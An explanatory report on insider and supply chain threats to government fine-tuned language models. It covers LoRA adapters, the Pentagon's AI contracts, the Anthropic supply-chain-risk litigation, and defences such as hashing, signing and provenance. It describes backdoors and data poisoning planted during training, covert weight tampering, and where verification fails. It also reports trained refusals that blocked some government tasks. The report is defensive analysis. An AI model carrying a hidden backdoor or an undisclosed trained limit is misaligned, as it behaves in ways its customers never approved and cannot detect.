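# Insider and supply chain threats to fine-tuned AI models for government customers

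## How a government fine-tune is made and who can change it

Governments have begun to use AI models fine-tuned, or trained further, for official work such as summarising intelligence reports or ordering spare parts. Many people handle such a model before officials use it: the company that built it, the contractors who prepared its training data, the operators of the computers and the agency's own staff. The training also runs on free software written by people the others may never have met. Insider and supply chain threats are the ways any of these people, or an outsider who has taken over their accounts or code, could change the model without the customer's knowledge. An insider is anyone with legitimate access, whether they work for the supplier, the contractor or the agency.

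In security engineering, integrity means that a model, its data and the systems that train and run it have not been changed without authorization. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions chosen by whoever planted it, and the trigger is the input or situation that sets it off. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to corrupt the trained model. It can plant a backdoor or simply make the model worse at its job. Whether a change is a breach depends on whether it was authorized. A ministry may order a model that declines fewer requests, but the same change would be a breach if a contractor's employee made it on nobody's orders, and nobody could tell which had happened from the finished model alone.

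### Base models, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model consists mostly of very large tables of numbers, called weights. The software converts text into numbers, multiplies them by one table after another, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights so that these probabilities better fit the training examples. A base model is a general-purpose model trained this way, which someone then trains further for a customer. This further training, or fine-tuning, changes how the model behaves using a much smaller set of examples, often requests paired with the answers the customer wants. A government fine-tune is a model fine-tuned for a government body or its contractor.

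In its plain form fine-tuning adjusts every weight and leaves behind a complete second model. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, that means another 350 gigabytes for each customised copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper route, whose name is short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a table W of the base model untouched and learns a correction to it:

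W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is small, and training adjusts only B and A, so it learns r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example dimension. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 per cent as many. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model before training, and any later difference comes from B and A.

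An adapter is the small file that holds these added numbers. Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by correcting only two kinds of table in GPT-3, at rank 4. A hundred customised versions need about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

A small adapter can change a model's behavior a lot, so the size of its file is a poor guide to its effect. Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million added weights for RoBERTa, a model with 125 million, and reached an average score of 87.2 on a standard set of language tests. Earlier work that adjusted all 125 million weights had reached 86.4. These were ordinary tasks on a model that is now old, and the experiment did not involve tampering.

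Adapters are also easy to share. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing stock of ready-made adapters on public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai, so a contractor can save time by starting from one made by someone they don't know. Engineers often add BA into W once and store only the sum, which runs as fast as the original but leaves no separate adapter file. Recovering the correction then requires subtracting the base model from the merged one, which a customer who never received the base model cannot do. Customers are usually in this position with closed commercial models, because the supplier does not release the weights.

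### From the first record to the closed network

Suppose a defence agency wants a model that reads maintenance reports and drafts orders for parts. Commercial practice shows the sequence of work, and public information about the Pentagon identifies who does some of it.

Agency staff first export several years of reports from their databases. A contractor then cleans the reports, using third-party software to read scanned pages, convert file formats and remove duplicates. People outside the project team could also have affected the data, including every clerk and mechanic who could write to those databases over the years, few of whom would have thought of themselves as working on AI.

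Next, a data contractor's employees, or sometimes a subcontractor's, usually supply the right answer for each report, using a web-based labelling tool that another company wrote. Increasingly, another AI model drafts the answers and people check a sample. That model is then also an outside component, with its own supplier and history.

Engineers at the model supplier or at an integrator, the firm that assembles the system for the agency, write the training code. Their script may be only a few hundred lines long, but it relies on packages that other people maintain for almost everything it does. The main one is PyTorch, the open-source framework for which Hu and colleagues released their original LoRA code. PyTorch in turn depends on numerical libraries and the chip maker's drivers. An installer typically fetches the packages from a public repository, along with any other packages they require.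 All of this code runs with access to the data and the weights.

A cloud operator's administrators control the machines, storage and scheduling software used for fine-tuning. The job usually runs inside a prebuilt software image, which adds more outside code. A technician who can only read the training data could leak it, while one whose account can overwrite the saved weights could tamper with the model. With many closed models, the agency uploads examples to the supplier's fine-tuning service and gets back permission to query the resulting model, so the supplier controls everything except the examples.

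Testers at the supplier, the integrator and the agency ask the new model questions with known answers, using a test program and often another AI model as the grader. How independent these tests are depends on who has seen the questions. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Under those agreements, the suppliers may receive "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases". Sharing these datasets is a sensible way to make a model better at defence work, but it also gives suppliers some of the material the customer would use to test their models.

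Release engineers then package the model. They may merge the adapter into the base model and compress the weights to a lower precision. They bundle the result with the software that runs it, filters, and a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before every conversation. Signatures and bills of materials, which record what is in the package, are added at this stage. Merging and compression change the weights, so earlier tests covered a slightly different model. Other firms often sit between the supplier and users at the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) profiled several, including Ask Sage, a platform that thousands of teams across the department use. Its founder put the market at about $2 billion.

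Moving a model onto a closed network, one with no connection to the public internet, changes who can reach the model. Cleared staff carry the files across on approved media or through a guarded gateway, and from then on the network's own administrators can alter them. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory's Venado supercomputer moved to a classified network in 2025 and by August was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). In announcing the project, OpenAI named Microsoft as its partner and said researchers from three national laboratories would share the machine.

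OpenAI's later deal with the Pentagon, which has used the name Department of War since a 2025 executive order, gives the supplier a much larger role after delivery. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, the company operates the surrounding safety software and updates the classifiers that screen how people use the models, and cleared OpenAI engineers assist the government. These controls exist to enforce limits on use, but the continuing access also both helps and threatens the system's integrity. It lets the company repair faults quickly, and it lets company insiders reach a system already in service.

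A fine-tune has to be updated when new reports arrive, packages need security patches or the supplier replaces the base model, and each update repeats every earlier step. An adapter is a correction to one particular W, so a new base model needs a new adapter. Changing supplier has the same effect on a larger scale. The Pentagon has just been through such a change after falling out with Anthropic over contract terms, a dispute still in the courts. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, put the migration of classified work at about 90 per cent complete. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still thought it unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. If any adapters existed for Anthropic's models, they could not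 have been reused with another supplier's model. Michael now wants several suppliers at once, which protects the department against the failure of one company but increases the number of pipelines that someone has to monitor.

### What is public about the Pentagon's models

The current arrangements date from July 2025, when the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Contract papers released to The Intercept describe a closer relationship than a software sale. All four companies agreed to brief the military on their models and may receive briefings on missions and threats in return. The stated hope was "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract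 provides for company engineers to work inside military units, including combatant commands.

From the published wording, "refinement" could equally mean fine-tuning or that the companies listen to complaints and improve the next general release.

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review (2026) reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Its source was a US defence official speaking on background, and the Pentagon did not comment. At the time, models already answered questions about classified material but were not trained on it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that a copy of the model would be trained on the data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare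 cases and with a clearance. Trials on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, would come first.

Experts worried that this plan could compromise secrecy. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* reports that Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared across the department could pass secrets to staff without the right clearance. Keeping most company staff away from the data also affects integrity, though less obviously. It removes a large group of possible tamperers, but it also prevents the people who know the model best from reviewing what went into it. That review is left to whichever cleared officials and contractors have the time and skill. It is unclear from the reporting whether any such training has begun.

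Access for commercial suppliers has meanwhile widened. On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. They are four model developers (OpenAI, Google, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI), the chip maker Nvidia, and three cloud operators (Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft). Some fill more than one role in the pipeline. In a July letter to the defense secretary, US Senator Warren (2026) complained that Congress had received no details of the contracts except that they permit all "lawful operational use". Warren asked what internal testing the department does to compare the accuracy and soundness of different suppliers' models, and why it chose Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

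Most defence staff use these products through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). At the end of August, the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and a version of ChatGPT called ChatGPT Mil, the latter after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that all three had cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorization for sensitive but unclassified data. That rating applies to the environment that stores and processes the data, not to the contents of the model weights.

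It is hard to establish how far anyone has trained these versions for the military, because the terms used to describe customization are so loose. Officials called ChatGPT Mil "tailored to warfighter needs", OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) presented a "custom ChatGPT", and Vincent wrote of "government-tuned" models without explaining the tuning in technical terms. A model could fit any of these descriptions without having its weights changed. An earlier product, ChatGPT Gov, was also a "customized version", which SiliconANGLE (2026) described in terms of hosting in Microsoft's government cloud and administrative controls. Staff can build "custom GPTs" in ChatGPT Mil, but in the commercial product these are saved instructions and files added to an unchanged model. A stronger hint of fine-tuning comes from June 2025, when OpenAI was offering government customers custom models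 for national security on "a limited basis", according to The American Bazaar (2025).

A system prompt is easier to check for tampering than a model's weights. Because the prompt is text, an administrator can compare it with last month's version and ask about any line that changed. A change to the weights consists of a few million altered numbers with no readable meaning, and far fewer people are equipped to look for one. An agency that believes it bought a configured product, when the supplier actually trained the model further, may check only the prompt and miss a change to the weights.

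In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reported that the released papers include an updated OpenAI contract, version P00003, with a clause asking for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both parties and dated February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version P00003 that day. OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to the clause. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans called the released document an earlier draft and said the company had rejected the language, the department had agreed to remove it, and the executed contract does not include it. However, the records request covered only final documents, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed to Biddle that the version with the clause was the executed one, then withdrew the confirmation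 hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI.

On this evidence the Pentagon did ask, but whether OpenAI agreed remains in dispute. OpenAI had stated in February that it was not supplying "guardrails off" models. Even an agreed clause would not settle the method, since a supplier can reduce refusals by fine-tuning the model, rewriting the system prompt or loosening the filters around the model. The episode matters here because integrity means freedom from unauthorized change, so an auditor who found a model that rarely refuses would need to know what the customer had authorized. In this case, a government lawyer got two different answers from the two parties' own paperwork in one day.

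Much else is not public. Later versions of the contracts added descriptions of deliverables, but the government redacted them, along with the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the papers released for Google or xAI, and was still waiting for documents on their classified deployments. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals are Other Transaction Agreements. Poulson pointed out in an article on an OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command that these agreements are exempt from disclosure on the government's spending website.

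It is also unclear how the models were tested. After the 2025 awards, DefenseScoop asked the CDAO whether and how it had vetted the four suppliers' models beforehand, and did not get a full answer. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that such evaluations normally take far longer than those contracts allowed, and that the department had recently halved its operational test office.

The largest gap in the public record is basic information about how many of the Pentagon's models have been fine-tuned, rather than only prompted and configured, and about who did the training and on what data. Without those facts, an outsider cannot estimate how many people have been in a position to change the weights.

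## The view that the supplier is the main danger

The company that trains a model can always change its weights. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on roughly that ground, using two statutes, and Anthropic sued over both decisions. The lawsuits have put a fair amount on the public record about what a supplier can do to a model after handing it over. The dispute was over two limits that Anthropic had written openly into its terms, which barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, and neither side showed any covert tampering.

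The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history of the dispute. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of February 27, 2026. Anthropic publicly refused the day before, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3.

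### The Pentagon's case

Most of the Pentagon's reasoning comes from a four-page memorandum dated March 2 by Emil Michael, its technology chief. Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model could drift, or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

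The government could cite two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked Anthropic's concerns to the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the executive's question as a sign that the company might disable its software.

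Both incidents are weak evidence of a danger to integrity, because nobody altered a deployed model in either case. The health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. As for the operation, the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Michael identified no step that anyone at Anthropic took to stop the use.

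The Pentagon has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the company being hostile. A model's behaviour comes largely from its training, which the supplier controls, and the customer cannot tell how the model will behave by inspecting its weights. AI also improves so quickly that a customer who stops taking new versions soon has an outdated model. The customer therefore has to keep installing new versions, and each one gives the supplier another chance to decide what the model will and won't do.

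The appeals court in Washington gave weight to this argument. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the worry about a real-time kill switch, since the Pentagon would still be left with an unpredictable model. He then wrote in the majority opinion that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to the uncertainty that commanders face when the vendor of a mission-critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses".

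### What Anthropic can and cannot reach

Anthropic responds first that it has no control over the deployed copy. It told the appeals court that it loses access to Claude once the military deploys it, and that no kill switch exists (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). The Northern District of California summarised a declaration with more detail from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. According to the declaration, Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and its role in deployment ends there. The copy on the government's systems is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. Claude Gov does include a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the scores do not reach Anthropic and the monitor cannot intervene. The company also had no technical means of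 enforcing the two limits that caused the dispute, which existed only as contract terms.

New versions must pass a check that the customer controls. Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like conventional software, so it has to train a replacement. Before anyone uses the new model, the cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this testing.

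This evidence comes from the company, which had an interest in appearing harmless. But the government operates the systems and was well placed to contradict the company, and it offered no rebuttal. Its lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in their own argument. By August they had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The Pentagon had also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it did not claim to have found any.

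The record supports the conclusion that Anthropic could not alter a deployed copy of Claude on the Pentagon's national security systems, because of how it delivered the model. A supplier with continuing access, such as OpenAI under its Pentagon agreement, would need much more evidence about what each party can change to make the same argument.

The supplier's lack of access also does not change what the weights contained when they arrived. Ordinary use of the model can trigger a backdoor planted during training, without any connection to the person who planted it. Lawfare reported that the government raised a similar concern in the California case, that Anthropic might have built undisclosed guardrails into its products. Even a well-intended undisclosed guardrail would be an integrity problem, because the model would behave in ways the customer never approved. The government produced no example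 of one and did not explain why its own tests would miss it. Whether tests can find a behaviour that nobody has described is a hard technical question, and neither side gave the court much evidence on it.

The Pentagon's case is strongest for future versions of a model, though the danger is easy to overstate. The Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon does not dispute that it decides when to deploy a new Anthropic model. If the company openly trained the next version to refuse certain missions, the department could reject it and keep the current one. It would lose some capability, and more over time, but its current model would not shut off during an operation. A covert change is more dangerous because the customer would willingly install the new version without knowing about the change.

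A customer can reduce this dependence by acquiring the right to modify the model. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide for its contracting officers on acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the department needs those rights to modify and upgrade its systems "with or without" the contractor's participation. The rights would in principle end the supplier's monopoly on the next version, but they are of little use to a customer who lacks either the model's weights or people able to train them. The work would also pass to another contractor or to the department's own engineers, who would then have the power that the Pentagon feared leaving with Anthropic.

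### Two statutes and two rulings

The courts reached opposite results partly because Congress had defined "supply chain risk" in two separate laws. It passed the first in 2010 because it worried that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The D.C. Circuit quotes the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

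| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
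| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products and the information in them |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Northern District of California set the designation aside, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, held that the 2010 law is aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the risk as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements. Lin found no reasoning to connect Anthropic's open refusal to sign a clause with a suspicion that it would poison its models. She observed that many defence technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued in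 public.

She also doubted the fear was sincere. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic due process, and that the designation was arbitrary and outside the statute.

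The appeals court was interpreting the later, broader definition. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this definition requires neither a bad motive nor secrecy. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those meanings, a supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating its design so as to deny a function. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

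The majority cited as evidence the restrictions that Anthropic admits to training into Claude. According to the D.C. Circuit, these had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users more than once. This seems to conflict with the California finding that the limits in dispute were only contractual, but both can be true because Anthropic trains some refusals into its models, such as a refusal to help make biological weapons, and imposes other limits by contract. The Pentagon objected to two of the contractual limits, while much of the appeals court's reasoning about manipulation concerns the trained ones.

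Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, above all "sabotage" and "maliciously". She concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception, which excludes a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. In the majority's favour, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had earlier written "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. But if "manipulate" covers any skilful control of a product, the more sinister words before it are almost redundant. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the legislative history also points to a narrower set of threats than the majority's dictionary definition covers.

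The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition, so the two statutory rulings can stand together. The courts disagreed about motive. Lin saw retaliation, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Katsas wrote that "The nub of this dispute was contractual", in an extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Henderson did not reach the question of motive.

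On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, citing three earlier cases in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force for now.

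Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, a supplier can be a supply chain risk even if every behaviour of its model is documented and nobody has tampered with the model's files. The legal label is therefore a poor guide to integrity in the sense security engineers use.

### What this means for other suppliers, and what it leaves out

Anyone who fine-tunes a model for a government is skilfully arranging how it operates, whether they developed the base model or are a small contractor adding an adapter. Nearly every such model declines some requests. In a line that CCIA quotes, Henderson wrote that a contractor able and willing to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so it has a stake in calling the ruling broad, but the definitions do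 make it broad. Suppliers are protected mostly by the rest of the statute, which requires an agency head to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Even so, the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" without examining each use of Claude.

A prudent supplier would write down every restriction it trains into a fine-tuned model and have the customer approve the list, which an auditor could then check the model against. But the ruling may also tempt some companies to declare fewer restrictions, if declaring one can lose them their place in the defence market. The customer's testers would then know less about the model they are testing. Henderson expected Anthropic's replacement to face a more direct choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the same designation. The ruling also affects companies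 that only use the excluded product. Attorneys at Blank Rome, writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

Excluding a supplier addresses distrust of one company but does not remove the underlying exposure, because whoever replaces Anthropic will also train each new version and deliver weights that nobody can read. If dependence on the supplier is as dangerous as Michael wrote, it is equally dangerous with the companies the Pentagon still uses. Earlier vetting did not settle whether Anthropic could be trusted either. The company held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after an 18-month review, and the Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about it before March 2.

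The argument is also incomplete because people within a supplier can have different aims. Even if the executives are honest and the contract is sound, one employee can alter the training data on behalf of somebody else. The company would then be a victim along with its customer, and its public attitude to the military would not reveal the threat. The argument also leaves out the maintainers of the software packages that run during training. They have no contract with the Pentagon, so it cannot remove the risk they pose by cancelling one.

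Michael's worry about new data applies more to a government fine-tune than it did to Claude. A deployed copy of Claude does not learn, but a fine-tune learns from whatever the agency and its labelling contractors put into the training examples. Anthropic's best evidence also suggests a danger on the customer's side. If the supplier cannot reach a model on a closed network, then only the prime contractor, the cloud operator's cleared staff, the agency's administrators, or an intruder using one of their accounts could alter it there.

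## The view that the chain of custody should be secured

Security agencies and software-security bodies propose protecting a model much as careful companies protect ordinary software. They would treat training data, weights and adapters as components, record where each one came from and who handled it, and check the record at every handover. The main attraction of this approach is that an administrator on a closed network can do it without understanding the weights.

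New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) set out the official version of this view in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance it issued on March 6, 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency. For data, the agencies recommend using reputable providers, holding outside data on an isolated system until it has passed automated tests, and checking its hashes or signatures. For models, they recommend file formats that hold only weights and a registry of the versions that staff have tested and approved. They also tell organisations to obtain a bill of materials for each AI system and to write security terms, such as audit rights, into contracts.

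The agencies warn that checking hashes and signatures only shows whether data matches what its source published, so it cannot reveal changes made before publication. The advice is voluntary, and each organisation decides which measures to adopt first.

### What each record shows

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so capitalizing one letter changes the whole result. There are about 10^77 possible values, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one. If two hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes. But a matching hash does not show who made the file, and it offers no protection against an intruder who can replace both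 the file and its published hash.

A signature ties the hash to a key holder. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key:

signature = Sign(private key, hash)

Anyone can then run a second formula on the public key, the hash and the signature, which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed that exact hash. This check does not test whether the file itself is any good.

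A model usually consists of several files, and signing each one separately would let someone mix old and new parts. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, describes how the customer's program verifies the signature, recomputes each hash from the files on disk and accepts the model only if every hash matches the manifest.

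Private keys can leak, and a thief's signatures look just like the owner's. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by giving the signer a short-lived certificate tied to an ordinary login. It also records identities and signatures in a transparency log, which anyone can read and nobody should be able to rewrite. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the customer's program checks the log during verification. Account owners who check the log can also find signatures they never made, though the log cannot prevent someone from misusing their accounts.

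A defence agency would probably not want a public log entry for every classified adapter. Maruseac and colleagues note that the OMS format also works with private Sigstore instances and an organisation's own keys. But the organisation's own administrators then run the log, and they are among the people it should help hold to account, so someone outside their team would need to keep a copy.

A provenance statement records how a file was made. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a statement in the common software format identifies the system that made the file, the instructions and settings it used, and the hash of every input. For a fine-tuned model, it would identify the training service, the version of the script, the base model and the dataset.

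How far to trust such a statement depends on who could have forged it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework that grades protection against forgery and tampering. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels. Level 0 has no requirements. At level 1, a provenance statement exists but is trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the statement, which protects against changes after the build. At level 3, the service also prevents one run from influencing another and keeps its signing key away from the steps that developers write. These controls protect against tampering during the build, including by insiders.

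SLSA's build levels are for software packages, so applying them to a model means treating the fine-tuning run as the build. At level 3, an engineer could not have the training script write its own provenance, and another job on the same cluster could not interfere with the run. The engineer could still start the run with a corrupted dataset, and the provenance would then contain the correct hash of that dataset.

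A software bill of materials lists the packages in a program, and an AI bill of materials adds information such as the sources of the training data and the model's known limitations. These inventories are most useful after something goes wrong. If a maintainer announces that one version of a package was compromised, an agency can look up which of its models used that version. But whoever compiles an inventory may leave components out, and listing a component does not show that it is sound.

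Each of these records is a claim made by someone. The Coalition for Secure AI's scheme therefore has the customer first decide whose claims to trust, and lets the customer withdraw that trust from anyone who turns out to have signed a false one. The threat of losing trust is a reasonable deterrent for a company that depends on its reputation, but a weaker one for a spy. In either case, the penalty comes after the agency has used the model.

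### An adapter altered in transit

Suppose a contractor has made an adapter that drafts orders for spare parts, and testers have approved it. A release engineer then hashes the adapter's weights, its configuration file and its base model, and signs a manifest containing the three hashes. While the adapter is being moved to the closed network, someone with access to the transfer server changes a few of its weights. The file keeps its name and size, and it still loads.

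The agency's administrator runs the verification program before installing the package. The signature on the manifest is valid because nobody touched the manifest, and the configuration file and base model match their hashes. But the adapter's weights were altered, so the program computes a different hash from the one the engineer signed and rejects the package.

The hash comparison caught this change, and the signature stopped the intruder from simply correcting the hash. Other changes fail at other points:

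| What the intruder changes | What fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The weights and their hash in the manifest | The signature | The engineer signed a different manifest |
| The weights, the manifest and the signature, using the intruder's own key | The identity check | The signature is valid but belongs to the wrong signer |
| The base model, leaving the adapter alone | The base model's hash | The manifest covers both parts |
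| The weights, with the signature deleted | Nothing, unless the agency refuses unsigned packages | There is no signed record to compare |

The identity check works only if the administrator decided beforehand whose signature to accept. The base model can be checked only if the manifest includes it, and a contractor who ships just an adapter could easily leave it out. Even an unaltered adapter produces the wrong model when it is applied to the wrong base, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that verification has to cover both the base model and the adapter and preserve the link between them.

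If an administrator checks the files on arrival but loads them a month later, the check will not detect changes made during that month. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises checking the files again just before loading them.

The contractor in this example also signed too late. If someone had swapped the adapter between evaluation and signing, the engineer would have signed the swapped file, and it would have passed every check. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible, since a malicious or compromised insider could alter a model between training and publication. Testers could then sign their results together with the hash of the file they tested. These signatures would expose changes made after training, but no signature can expose a change made before the first one.

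### Conversions, mislabelled adapters and unsafe files

Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model changes its file, so the earlier signature no longer matches and someone has to sign the new version. The customer then has to trust that the new file came from the old one.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often an outsider could check a quantized model, one compressed to run on cheaper computers, by repeating the conversion and comparing the result byte for byte. They could assess 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for such models. None recorded the settings of the machine and compiler that did the compression, so none disclosed enough for an outsider to do this check under the study's rules.

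Settings missing from a compressed model's published description can affect its weights. Two honest people compressing the same model on different processors can get different files, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. Publishing the missing settings looks like a fairly easy remedy. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai first used only the published descriptions and could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files that most users would choose. When they added two missing details, one compiler setting and the precision used for each table of weights, they exactly reproduced seven of the eight files they tried, including 8-bit files.

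A contractor that compresses a government fine-tune could record those details at almost no cost. A signature on the compressed file would not be enough by itself, because a dishonest contractor could sign a corrupted file.

Records can also be wrong without malice. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) examined six public adapters listed for the same Llama 3.1 model and excluded two. One had no effect on the model. The other's configuration file gave an older Llama 3 model as its base, contradicting the public listing. A signature would have been valid on both. Someone has to compare the records with each other, and the audit suggests that even a simple comparison finds mistakes.

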